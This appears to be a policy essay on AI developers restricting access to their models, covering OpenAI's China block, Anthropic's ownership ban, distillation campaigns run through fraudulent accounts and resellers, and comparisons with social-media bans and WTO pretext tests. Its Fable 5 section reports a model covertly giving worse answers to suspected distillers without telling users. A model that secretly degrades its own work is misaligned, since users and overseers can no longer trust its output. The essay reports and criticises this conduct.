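OpenAI had never officially offered its services in mainland China or Hong Kong, but developers there could often reach its API anyway. In late June 2024 it emailed them to say that it had detected traffic from an unsupported region and would block it from 9 July. TechNode (2024) lists Russia and Iran among the other places affected. A spokeswoman described the block as an additional step against traffic from places OpenAI did not support, but Bloomberg could not establish what had prompted it (*OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China*, 2024). GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reports that no government action had forced the block.

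Lu suggests several possible motives in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. A hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023, and in February 2024 the company had closed accounts linked to state-backed hackers from China and three other countries. OpenAI may also have feared that Chinese developers would copy its models, or expected Washington to extend export controls from chips to cloud services.

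A security motive is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, did next. On 25 June it published a guide in Chinese to moving from OpenAI's own service to Microsoft's cloud, where business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models. They had to apply with company details or a work email address, so Microsoft had at least some idea who they were. But customers told Lu's sources that they had little trouble getting access, and some reportedly used it to train their own models, which Microsoft said its terms forbade. The block therefore kept few determined companies from using the technology, and it may have done more to help OpenAI comply with rules it expected.

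Like Microsoft, Chinese AI companies gained from the block. Zhipu offered 150 million free tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use, to customers who switched, and Baidu made its best model free for the first time. The chairman of the security firm Qihoo 360 called the block an opportunity to move to Chinese models. Developers who spoke to Lu were fairly calm, since many already used resellers or virtual private networks to hide their location. But an industry insider quoted by Chen in *Tech war* saw the block as a further US restriction on China's access to AI. OpenAI had given no reason that might have corrected this impression.

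Anthropic gave a fuller explanation in September 2025, when it barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it does not serve. The ban applied wherever the company operated, so it covered a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. It also covered access through cloud services and took effect immediately, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*.

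Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives both security and commercial reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of where their staff work or what those staff would prefer. The same companies could also use Claude to improve their own models and compete with trusted firms from the United States and its allies. Anthropic gives both reasons in the same paragraph, so its motives were mixed by its own account.

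An executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic expected competitors to pick up some of that business. This is fairly good evidence that the motive wasn't quick profit, but weaker evidence against a longer-term motive, because a company might give up that much to slow future rivals or please Washington. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told AFP that the immediate effect might be modest, since many Chinese groups had already chosen local models.

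RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the details but that China opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technology and trade. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, called the announcement ideologically charged and denied that foreign companies were using American technology to serve their militaries. The ownership threshold can also be criticised on practical grounds, because a company with a 45% Chinese owner may face the same pressure from Beijing as one with a 55% owner, while a majority-owned games studio may pose no danger. Anthropic probably chose 50% because ownership is easier to check than intentions.

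### Distillation

Anthropic's worry that rivals would use Claude to improve their own models was largely about distillation. To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, stores the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Where possible, the developer also collects the reasoning behind each answer, because the new model learns more from the reasoning and answer together than from the answer alone. The method is cheap because someone else has already paid to create a model that answers well. Companies routinely use it on their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

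Blocking distillation protects both the developer's lead and the public, so the block alone is weak evidence of which one the developer cared about more. The breadth of the rule is better evidence. Anthropic's terms bar American as well as Chinese companies from training competing models on Claude, which fear of the Chinese military would not explain.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more fraudulent accounts. According to Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese intellectual property specialist thought American companies had turned to lobbying because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for them to sue.

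The White House took up the accusation in April, calling the campaigns industrial-scale theft. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They alleged that the companies spread their requests over many accounts, sent them through resellers that removed identifying data, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. They also argued that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had taken. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with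 Chinese government awareness".

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a normal, neutral technique that American companies also use, and that some of them have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and of seeking a monopoly. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation".

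The two governments were partly arguing about different things. The agencies accepted that distillation is common but objected to its scale and to the disguised traffic, while the ministry mostly defended the technique. The ministry had been less consistent in July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* describes a statement in which the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that companies in both countries do so widely.

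American officials also made the charge of pretext easier to believe. On the day the agencies published their accusations, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us", as the Associated Press (2026) reported. The remark suggests that security was not his only concern, though it does not weaken the evidence of fake accounts.

American companies are also divided. In July Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers to use narrow legal remedies and not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised copying. These companies have their own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to any lawful customer and Meta publishes some of its models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that artists, authors and publishers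 are suing American developers for training on their work without permission. This does not excuse fraud by others, but it puts the developers in an awkward position when they argue for a rule against unauthorised copying.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a hidden safeguard covering requests about building frontier language models, for example by designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. The Stimson Center's account, in which Fable silently passed distillation requests to an older model, does not match the original system card, the document in which Anthropic disclosed its safety measures. According to the card, Fable told users when it blocked a distillation attempt. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage.

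Fable kept answering these requests itself, but less well, rather than handing them to another model. Anthropic's methods included altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and retraining a small part of the model's weights. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic gave three reasons for limiting this kind of work. In its *System Card* (2026), it wrote that it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It added that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. A spokesperson then told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026) that the safeguards would protect national security by stopping adversaries from using Claude to catch up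 with American and allied chips and software. Each reason is plausible, but all three apply to the same people, those trying to build a rival to Claude.

The loudest complaints came from researchers outside China. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) quotes Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect, who felt Anthropic was telling the public "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research". The research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable had degraded its work on running models efficiently. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its best model for its own frontier work and let everyone else use it. Such a restriction would hold Anthropic back without protecting it from competitors. Anthropic took a small step in that direction in November by adopting a 14-day wait, but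 others remain restricted as well.

By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and changed the policy. Fable would now visibly pass such requests to the older Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said it had wanted to launch quickly, and a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weak points. It also said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and interrupt fewer innocent users.

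This explanation makes technical sense, but it leaves out the effect of concealment on everyone else. A researcher who gets a poor answer from a model with a hidden safeguard cannot tell whether it is an ordinary mistake or deliberate sabotage. Even if the safeguard affects only 3 requests in 10,000, people have reason to doubt the answers to the other 9,997. Disclosure removed that doubt without lifting the restriction. Willison welcomed the disclosure but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

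The restriction may have been less effective than people expected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Chinese developers might find it nearly impossible to use Fable to speed up their own work. By September the US agencies alleged that Moonshot had taken significant amounts of data from Fable to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. Because of the June suspension, Fable had been available to the public for only about 18 days before that release. An automated campaign could collect many answers in that time, but Moonshot would have had to train on them very quickly.

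The agencies also suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them, but inform legitimate researchers. Anthropic had apologised for something similar three months earlier. The Next Web objects that every wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

In the Pentagon dispute, a government customer accused Anthropic of using its control over a model as leverage. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It relaxed its usual terms for national-security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

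In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work either.

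Amodei accepted in a public statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement, and that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

The government has a serious argument. Elected officials and the law already limit what the armed forces may do, and voters cannot remove a software company's executives. Commanders also need to know that a system will work in the middle of an operation, even when it is unclear whether a use is permitted. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, defends Hegseth by arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Many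 foreign governments have a similar worry about relying on American AI.

Anthropic could reply that a supplier is free to refuse some kinds of work, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. Anthropic's limits didn't protect any of its own products from competition, and keeping them put a large contract at risk. The Pentagon also formally declared the software a risk only after Anthropic had refused its demand. That timing fits retaliation, but it also fits the government's account, in which the refusal showed that Anthropic was unreliable.

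Hegseth's conduct meets the definition of coercion because he made a demand, set a deadline and imposed a penalty that went beyond declining to buy. Anthropic was using its control over Claude to limit what the Pentagon did, but it threatened only to withhold its own product for two purposes. Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that this dispute and the June directive together establish that the government, not companies, will decide whether a model or a use is too dangerous.

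Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which the department had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by that law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic disagreed with the September decision and was considering further review.

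The technology industry's trade association, CCIA, objected to the appeals ruling. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the kinds of conduct that can make a company a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty. A developer that wants government work may now hesitate to write a safety limit into its contract.

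### Rules, notice and rivalry

| Case | Rule relied on | Notice | Did the two sides compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, 2025 | No published rule cited | Less than a week | Yes, in coding tools and through the expected buyer |
| OpenAI's API access, 2025 | Ban on building competing products | The rule was already in the terms | Yes |
| OpenAI's block on China and other places, 2024 | Existing list of supported places | About two weeks | With some of those blocked |
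| Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | New ownership threshold in the terms | None | With some of those barred |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, 2026 | Ban on developing competing models | A passage in a 319-page document | With many of those affected |
| Military use of Claude, 2026 | Limits in the contract | Known before the dispute | No |

A written rule gives the two sides something specific to argue about. OpenAI could say that it respected Anthropic's decision and dispute whether testing counted as a violation, while Windsurf had no clause to dispute and complained about Anthropic's conduct in general. It was also easier for OpenAI to stay calm, because its main product did not depend on Claude. Written rules are less reassuring when only certain customers are in a position to break them. For example, a ban on building competing models formally applies to every customer but has no practical effect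 on a hospital.

Short notice is easier to justify for a security restriction than for a commercial one. If Anthropic had given Chinese-owned companies a month's notice, they could have used it to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic had no comparable reason to cut off Windsurf quickly, since the takeover had been rumoured since April. A developer that gives little notice and cites no urgent danger has probably put its own convenience ahead of its customers'.

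Competition between the two sides is the best reason to suspect a commercial motive, and in the Windsurf case the suspicion was correct. But a developer may meet resistance even when it has no competing interest. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had put its limits in writing, the department knew about them beforehand, and the company had no rival product to protect. Hegseth still rejected the limits because he denied that a supplier had any right to set them.

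## Cases: social media bans and cloud cutoffs

Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, made a similar objection in January 2021, when American social media companies suspended President Donald Trump. Researchers have since measured the suspensions' effects, and Trump's return to office has shown how easily they could be reversed.

### The suspension of Donald Trump

On 6 January 2021, Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol while Congress was counting the votes that confirmed his election defeat. During the riot he posted a video on Facebook and Instagram that told the rioters to go home, but repeated his claim that the election was a fraud and added, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video after 80 minutes. It removed a second post, which referred to "great patriots", after eight minutes, and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block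 indefinitely, saying he might use his accounts to contribute to further violence. Twitter banned him on 8 January and removed about 70,000 other accounts at around the same time.

Merkel disputed the platforms' right to decide on the social media bans on Trump, which her spokesman called problematic. He said the state may limit freedom of opinion, but only "according to the law and within the framework defined by legislators" (Euronews, 2021). Jennen and Nussbaum (2021) described the response from Germany and France as unexpected support for Trump, whom neither government liked much.

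Facebook referred the case to its Oversight Board, an outside panel it had created to review its decisions. In a statement to the board, Trump's side argued that neither post threatened public safety, so safety could not have been Facebook's real reason for the suspension. In May 2021 the Oversight Board's *Former President Trump's suspension* rejected that argument. Both posts praised people taking part in a riot, and the board found a clear and immediate risk of harm. It concluded that Facebook was justified in suspending him on 6 January and in extending the suspension the next day.

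However, the board found no basis for making the suspension indefinite. Facebook's published rules allowed it to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or close the account permanently. They did not mention indefinite suspension, and Facebook gave the board no earlier example of one. The board warned that unlimited discretion can lead to rules being applied selectively, and gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that its rules allowed.

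Some details in the ruling make Facebook's motive harder to judge. Facebook had removed five earlier posts from Trump's page for breaking its rules but had never restricted the account. The sudden severity is consistent with a real emergency, but also with a company that had been unwilling to offend a sitting president and had less to fear from one about to leave office. Facebook told the board that a permanent block might be appropriate partly because Trump was no longer president, a reason with no obvious connection to violence. The board asked 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven and part of two others, including whether politicians or their staff had contacted it about the suspension. Senators asked for a similar record after the Fable shutdown.

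In *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*, Clegg (2021) wrote on Facebook's behalf that the suspension had been "necessary and right", and acknowledged the board's criticism that it was open-ended. A month later, Facebook set the suspension at two years, after which it would ask experts whether the risk to public safety had receded.

### Amazon and Parler

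Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, removed very few posts. It claimed 15 million accounts and ran on servers rented from Amazon Web Services. On Saturday 9 January, Amazon told Parler that the network posed "a very real risk to public safety" and that Amazon would stop hosting it just before midnight on Sunday. Parler went offline and sued.

Parler argued that safety was a pretext, because Amazon had taken no action against Twitter, whose users behaved the same way. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) rejected this argument because Amazon did not host Twitter's main service. Amazon had signed a contract in December to start hosting it but had not yet done so in January, so it had no service to suspend. Another Amazon customer with a similar number of violent posts would have been a better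 comparison, but Parler did not name one. Critics of the June 2026 order had a related problem when they compared Fable with models that officials considered less capable.

The companies also disagreed about how much warning Parler had received. Amazon said it had repeatedly complained to Parler about violent posts over several weeks. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said Amazon had first mentioned a breach of contract only hours before the cutoff, and had until then seemed to want more of Parler's business. One clause of the contract gave a customer 30 days to fix a breach, but the next allowed Amazon to immediately suspend a customer in breach. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might encourage violence, so the judge thought Amazon was probably within its rights.

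The judge was deciding only whether to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued, and neither side had yet been required to hand over internal documents. PBS NewsHour's *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says* (2021) reports that she did not dismiss Parler's underlying claims. Her ruling shows that Parler had almost no evidence of a pretext, but it doesn't show that Amazon had no other motive.

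### What the bans did

Stefan McCabe and colleagues studied Twitter's removal of the 70,000 accounts in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, published in Nature in 2024. They followed about 550,000 American Twitter users matched to voter records and counted links to websites known for false information. Danelski (2024), in *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse*, reports that people who followed the banned accounts shared more of these links than the average user in the study before the bans, and fewer afterward. More than half of the roughly 600 users who had shared an outsized portion of the misinformation dropped out of that group. The number of users sharing QAnon conspiracy material fell from about 650 to 200 in two weeks, partly because many left Twitter voluntarily.

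The bans came in the same week as the riot, and Trump left office soon afterwards, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that McCabe and colleagues could not reliably say how much of it the bans caused. The results also cover only Twitter, and people who left could have posted the same links elsewhere.

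*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) examined what Parler users did on other sites after Parler shut down. The data came from people who had let the Nielsen Company track their computers or phones. The study compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites but hardly used Parler. For each group, it calculated how much the chance of visiting a site on a given day changed after the shutdown, then subtracted one group's change from the other's. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of events that influenced both groups equally.

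| Change in the daily chance of a visit, in percentage points | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 | −17.6 |
| Other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble | +10.9 | +15.9 |

The shutdown stopped activity on Parler for about six weeks, until the site returned with a new host on 25 February. But Parler's users visited other fringe sites more often, and their overall use of such sites did not fall significantly. The study measured only visits, so it does not show whether the material people found on Gab was more or less violent than what they had read on Parler.

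*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) tests whether the bans radicalised people who stayed on Twitter, as some had expected. Buntain and Snegovaya studied people who had given their Twitter names in a survey before the bans. They scored the news links each person shared from left to right, and compared the trend with that of similar accounts on Reddit, which had no such mass removal. Liberals and conservatives on Twitter moved further apart immediately after the bans. Users also became more extreme, by roughly the distance between the Washington Post and HuffPost on this scale. They returned to their earlier level within a few weeks, then kept moving towards the centre. The Reddit accounts showed neither change.

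That is encouraging if the worry is a lasting backlash. But the analysis of news links covered only people who shared news on Twitter both before and after the bans, and conservatives were less likely to stay active. Some of the angriest users may have left the sample by leaving Twitter. Buntain and Snegovaya found few links to Parler, Gab or BitChute, which they took as a sign that few users had migrated. But most people who visit a fringe site never post a link to it, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues have better evidence on migration.

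The bans were even less successful against false claims about vaccines. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues analysed more than 400 million posts about vaccines in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025). The removals reduced activity among the targeted accounts, but posts from those accounts and from others with similar politics then spread further and linked to less reliable sources. Vaccine-sceptical groups wrote about 25% of the posts before Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation and about 60% by the end of 2022. The arrival of the vaccines during this period probably explains part of the rise.

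None of these studies can establish why the companies acted, because a politically motivated ban could reduce misinformation as much as a sincere one. They also don't directly measure whether users thought the bans were fair, though other researchers have asked people about this in experiments.

### The reversal

Trump regained his Twitter account in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Meta, Facebook's parent company, restored his accounts in early 2023, after their two-year suspension ended, and YouTube followed in March. Joe Biden was still president, so these decisions were not concessions to a Trump administration, although Trump was already running for president again. Meta did roughly what it had said in 2021 it would do, while Twitter had a new owner with a different view of free speech.

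Trump sued Meta, Twitter and YouTube in 2021, and legal experts gave him little chance of winning. A federal judge dismissed the Twitter case in 2022. All three companies settled in 2025, after Trump had won the 2024 election. Meta agreed to pay $25 million, X (formerly Twitter) $10 million and YouTube $24.5 million. Ortutay and Liedtke (2025), in *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle lawsuit over Trump's account suspension*, note that $22 million of YouTube's payment was for a trust and the construction of a White House ballroom, and that the company did not admit liability. The heads of Meta and of YouTube's parent, Alphabet, had attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

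Trump's legal arguments were no stronger than in 2021, but he now controlled the agencies that regulate these companies. If he had lost the election, the companies would probably have kept defending the cases. The X settlement is the weakest evidence of pressure, since Musk had contributed heavily to Trump's campaign. We also can't tell from the settlements whether the suspensions were justified, because $24.5 million is trivial for Alphabet and a quarrel with the president could cost it far more.

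On 7 January 2025, two weeks before the inauguration, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Outside organisations had rated claims on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta showed posts rated false to fewer people, according to PolitiFact, one of those organisations. Meta replaced the programme with notes written by users, a system X already had.

Meta explained the decision as a response to lost trust. Its new policy chief, the prominent Republican Joel Kaplan, accused the fact-checkers of "too much political bias", according to Axios' *Meta eliminating fact-checking to combat "censorship"* (2025). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called the election a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech (The Washington Times, 2025). When asked whether his threats against Zuckerberg had caused the change, Trump answered "probably", according to *Meta replaces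 fact-checking with X-style community notes* (Chan, Ortutay and Riccardi, 2025).

Both explanations are partly true in the account of Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook. She said in BNN Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg lifts US content guardrails in a Trump friendly shift* (2025) that Zuckerberg adapts to every new administration, and that his team uses elections to judge both where society stands and "who the regulator is going to be". Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas Exane thought better relations with Trump might also help Meta influence a Supreme Court decision on banning TikTok, one of its main competitors.

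Republicans in Congress spent much of Biden's presidency investigating what they called censorship by technology companies. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. His letter supported the suspicion that some decisions Meta had presented as its own began with a government request. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, now under Trump's appointees, opened an inquiry into platforms that limit users because of what they say. The inquiry may have been a sincere response to the earlier government pressure, but it also served as a warning to companies about what the new government wanted.

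Conservatives' distrust of the platforms was real and predated the change of government. It gave Trump a constituency for reversing the bans and made Kaplan's explanation believable. But political power explains the timing better than distrust alone. The companies had defended the lawsuits for years, then settled all three within months of Trump's return, and Meta dropped its fact-checkers two weeks before he took office. Meta had fixed the vague penalty criticised by the Oversight Board years earlier, so the penalty's loss of legitimacy cannot have been decisive in 2025.

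### Three Microsoft cutoffs

Microsoft's 2025 cutoffs resemble AI restrictions more closely than Trump's suspension does, because the customers lost hosted services they needed for their work. In two of the three cases, Microsoft was responding to sanctions, which legally restrict dealings with particular people or organisations.

In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and of US allies, especially Israel. Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, was the first person sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many people in Europe concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that a process involving both organisations had ended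 with the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The report and Microsoft's statement can both be true, since Khan could lose his account while his colleagues kept theirs. Microsoft did not publicly explain who had disconnected him.

The second case involves Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft blocked its email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that an American company was applying European rules to an Indian business inside India when neither Indian nor American law required it to. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. The quick restoration suggests that the sanctions left Microsoft some choice,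 and that it at first chose the most cautious reading of them.

Microsoft made the third cutoff without a government order. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft opened a review, using its own business records without reading the customer's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. In September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but continued its other work for the Israeli military.

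Microsoft's stated reason in the Israeli case matches what it did, because it cut off the services connected with the surveillance and left others running. Employees and investors had also protested for months, and an earlier review had found no evidence of misuse. The press report and the protests probably explain why Microsoft looked again, but they do not make the rule a pretext. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's European servers soon after the story appeared, much as Parler's users had found other sites.

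In the two sanctions cases, the governments' motives matter more than Microsoft's, because the governments chose the targets and Microsoft wanted to avoid penalties. The US sanctions on Khan were openly coercive, since they were meant to change the court's conduct. The EU sanctioned Nayara to reduce Russia's oil income during the war in Ukraine. Neither the US nor the EU claimed that Khan's or Nayara's use of email was dangerous.

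Merkel's principle that elected governments should decide is awkward to apply here. The Israeli case does not satisfy it, because a company enforced its own terms. The sanctions cases formally do, because public authorities had acted under laws, but Khan and Nayara had no vote in the places that made those laws. The principle does not settle which government should decide for a customer abroad. European officials faced the same difficulty with the June 2026 order.

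### What carries over to AI models

The Oversight Board's objection to an indefinite penalty also applies to AI restrictions. The Commerce Department's first letter set no end date, and officials named different conditions for lifting the controls. The board recommended setting a fixed term, checking before it ends whether the danger has passed, and setting a new fixed term if it has not. A government could do the same when restricting a model, without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

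Evidence is harder to share in AI cases than in cases about speech. Anyone could read Trump's posts and decide whether they encouraged violence, and Amazon could give the judge examples from Parler. Officials can seldom publish a working jailbreak, so the public has to rely more on what the decision-maker says about the model's capabilities.

The measured effects of the bans are also a poor guide to the effects of restricting an AI model. Misinformation does much of its harm by reaching many people, so a ban that halves its circulation is useful even if some users move elsewhere. When the restricted model has a dangerous capability, one skilled attacker who finds a substitute may be enough to cause a disaster. But substitutes may also be harder to find. Parler's users could switch to Gab for free and lose very little, while someone cut off from the best AI model may find only weaker ones.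 Restricting a model that is well ahead of its competitors should therefore work better than Parler's shutdown did, until those competitors catch up.

The bans also affected far fewer bystanders. Facebook suspended Trump for what he had posted, and he could contest that judgment before the board or change what he wrote. The June order covered every foreign user regardless of conduct, so a Canadian paralegal or a British doctor had nothing to defend or correct. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, Nayara's employees lost their email because of who owned the company. Merkel publicly criticised Trump's suspension even though it involved a single account and he could still use the White House press room.

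## Legal tests for pretext

Courts and trade tribunals must rule on safety restrictions even when nobody can prove the decision-maker's motive. They mostly look at things they can check, such as whether the restriction was necessary, whether the decision-maker treated similar cases alike, what evidence it had at the time and whether it followed the required procedure. A government or company can lose on any of these points without a finding that anyone lied.

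### The general exceptions in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets its members break ordinary trade rules for certain public purposes. For goods, Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lists these purposes. When a country says that it restricted trade to protect health, a WTO panel works through the claim in order:

1. The complaining country shows that the measure breaks a trade rule, such as the general prohibition on import and export bans.
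2. The defending country shows that it designed the measure to protect human, animal or plant life or health.
3. The panel decides whether the measure is necessary. It weighs the importance of the purpose, how much the measure contributes to it and how much trade the measure restricts. The complaining country can propose a milder alternative, and the defending country must then explain why that would protect people less well or is not realistically available.
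4. The panel examines how the defending country applies the measure. The opening paragraph of Article XX, known as the chapeau, forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. It also forbids disguised restrictions on trade.

The chapeau is the closest thing trade law has to a test for pretext. Under it, a country with a genuine purpose and a necessary measure can still lose because it makes exceptions unrelated to that purpose.

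### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

Brazil lost in this way in 2007. It had banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres given a new tread and usually become waste sooner than new ones. Brazil imposed the ban because discarded tyres collect rainwater in which dengue-carrying mosquitoes breed, and because tyre fires give off toxic smoke. The European Communities, whose companies exported retreads, challenged the ban and suggested that Brazil could instead collect and dispose of its waste tyres more carefully. The WTO's Appellate Body thought these methods carried risks of their own or would at best supplement the ban, and it accepted that the ban was necessary.

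However, Brazil admitted retreads from Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. It made this exemption after Uruguay challenged the ban in arbitration within the bloc and won, according to the Center for Inter-legality Research's *Brazil — Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*. Brazilian judges had also issued injunctions that let domestic companies import used tyres and retread them.

The Appellate Body rejected the panel's view that imports from Mercosur were too small to matter. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, the Appellate Body judged the discrimination in light of the ban's objective. Brazil's loss in an arbitration was not a health reason to treat a discarded tyre from Uruguay differently from one from France, since both hold the same amount of water. The Appellate Body found both arbitrary or unjustifiable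 discrimination and a disguised restriction on trade, although it accepted that Brazil had not acted on a whim.

The test protects outsiders from unequal treatment but not from strict treatment, because a country that loses on these grounds can comply by closing the loopholes, which makes its restriction stricter. Brazil told the WTO in January 2008 that it intended to comply, according to the US Trade Representative's summary, *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*.

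A foreign government would struggle to bring the June 2026 order before the WTO on this basis. The GATT covers goods. The companion agreement on services has similar exceptions, but it mainly protects foreign companies that sell services, not foreign customers who buy them. The reasoning still helps in judging the order, though.

Anthropic had no fix ready on 12 June, so a complete stop was easier to defend that day than a week later. The obvious milder alternative was to block only the countries whose military intelligence services worried Lutnick, though a determined attacker could have evaded the block by disguising their location. Officials could also have left Mythos 5 with its vetted partners, as they partly did two weeks later. To judge whether the stop was necessary, a tribunal would need to know whether officials considered these options and why they rejected them.

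The partial reopening on 26 June looks harder to defend under the tyre ruling. Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them American organisations, in a letter quoted by Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. One possible reason is that American officials can supervise an American power company more easily than a German one, which relates to the danger of the model leaking. A wish to secure American networks first would not relate to that danger, since both companies face the same attackers. The public facts suggest that the government would have trouble justifying the exclusion of foreign organisations, especially a public body such as ENISA. They don't show how the Commerce Department drew up its list or whether it assessed any foreign organisation for it.

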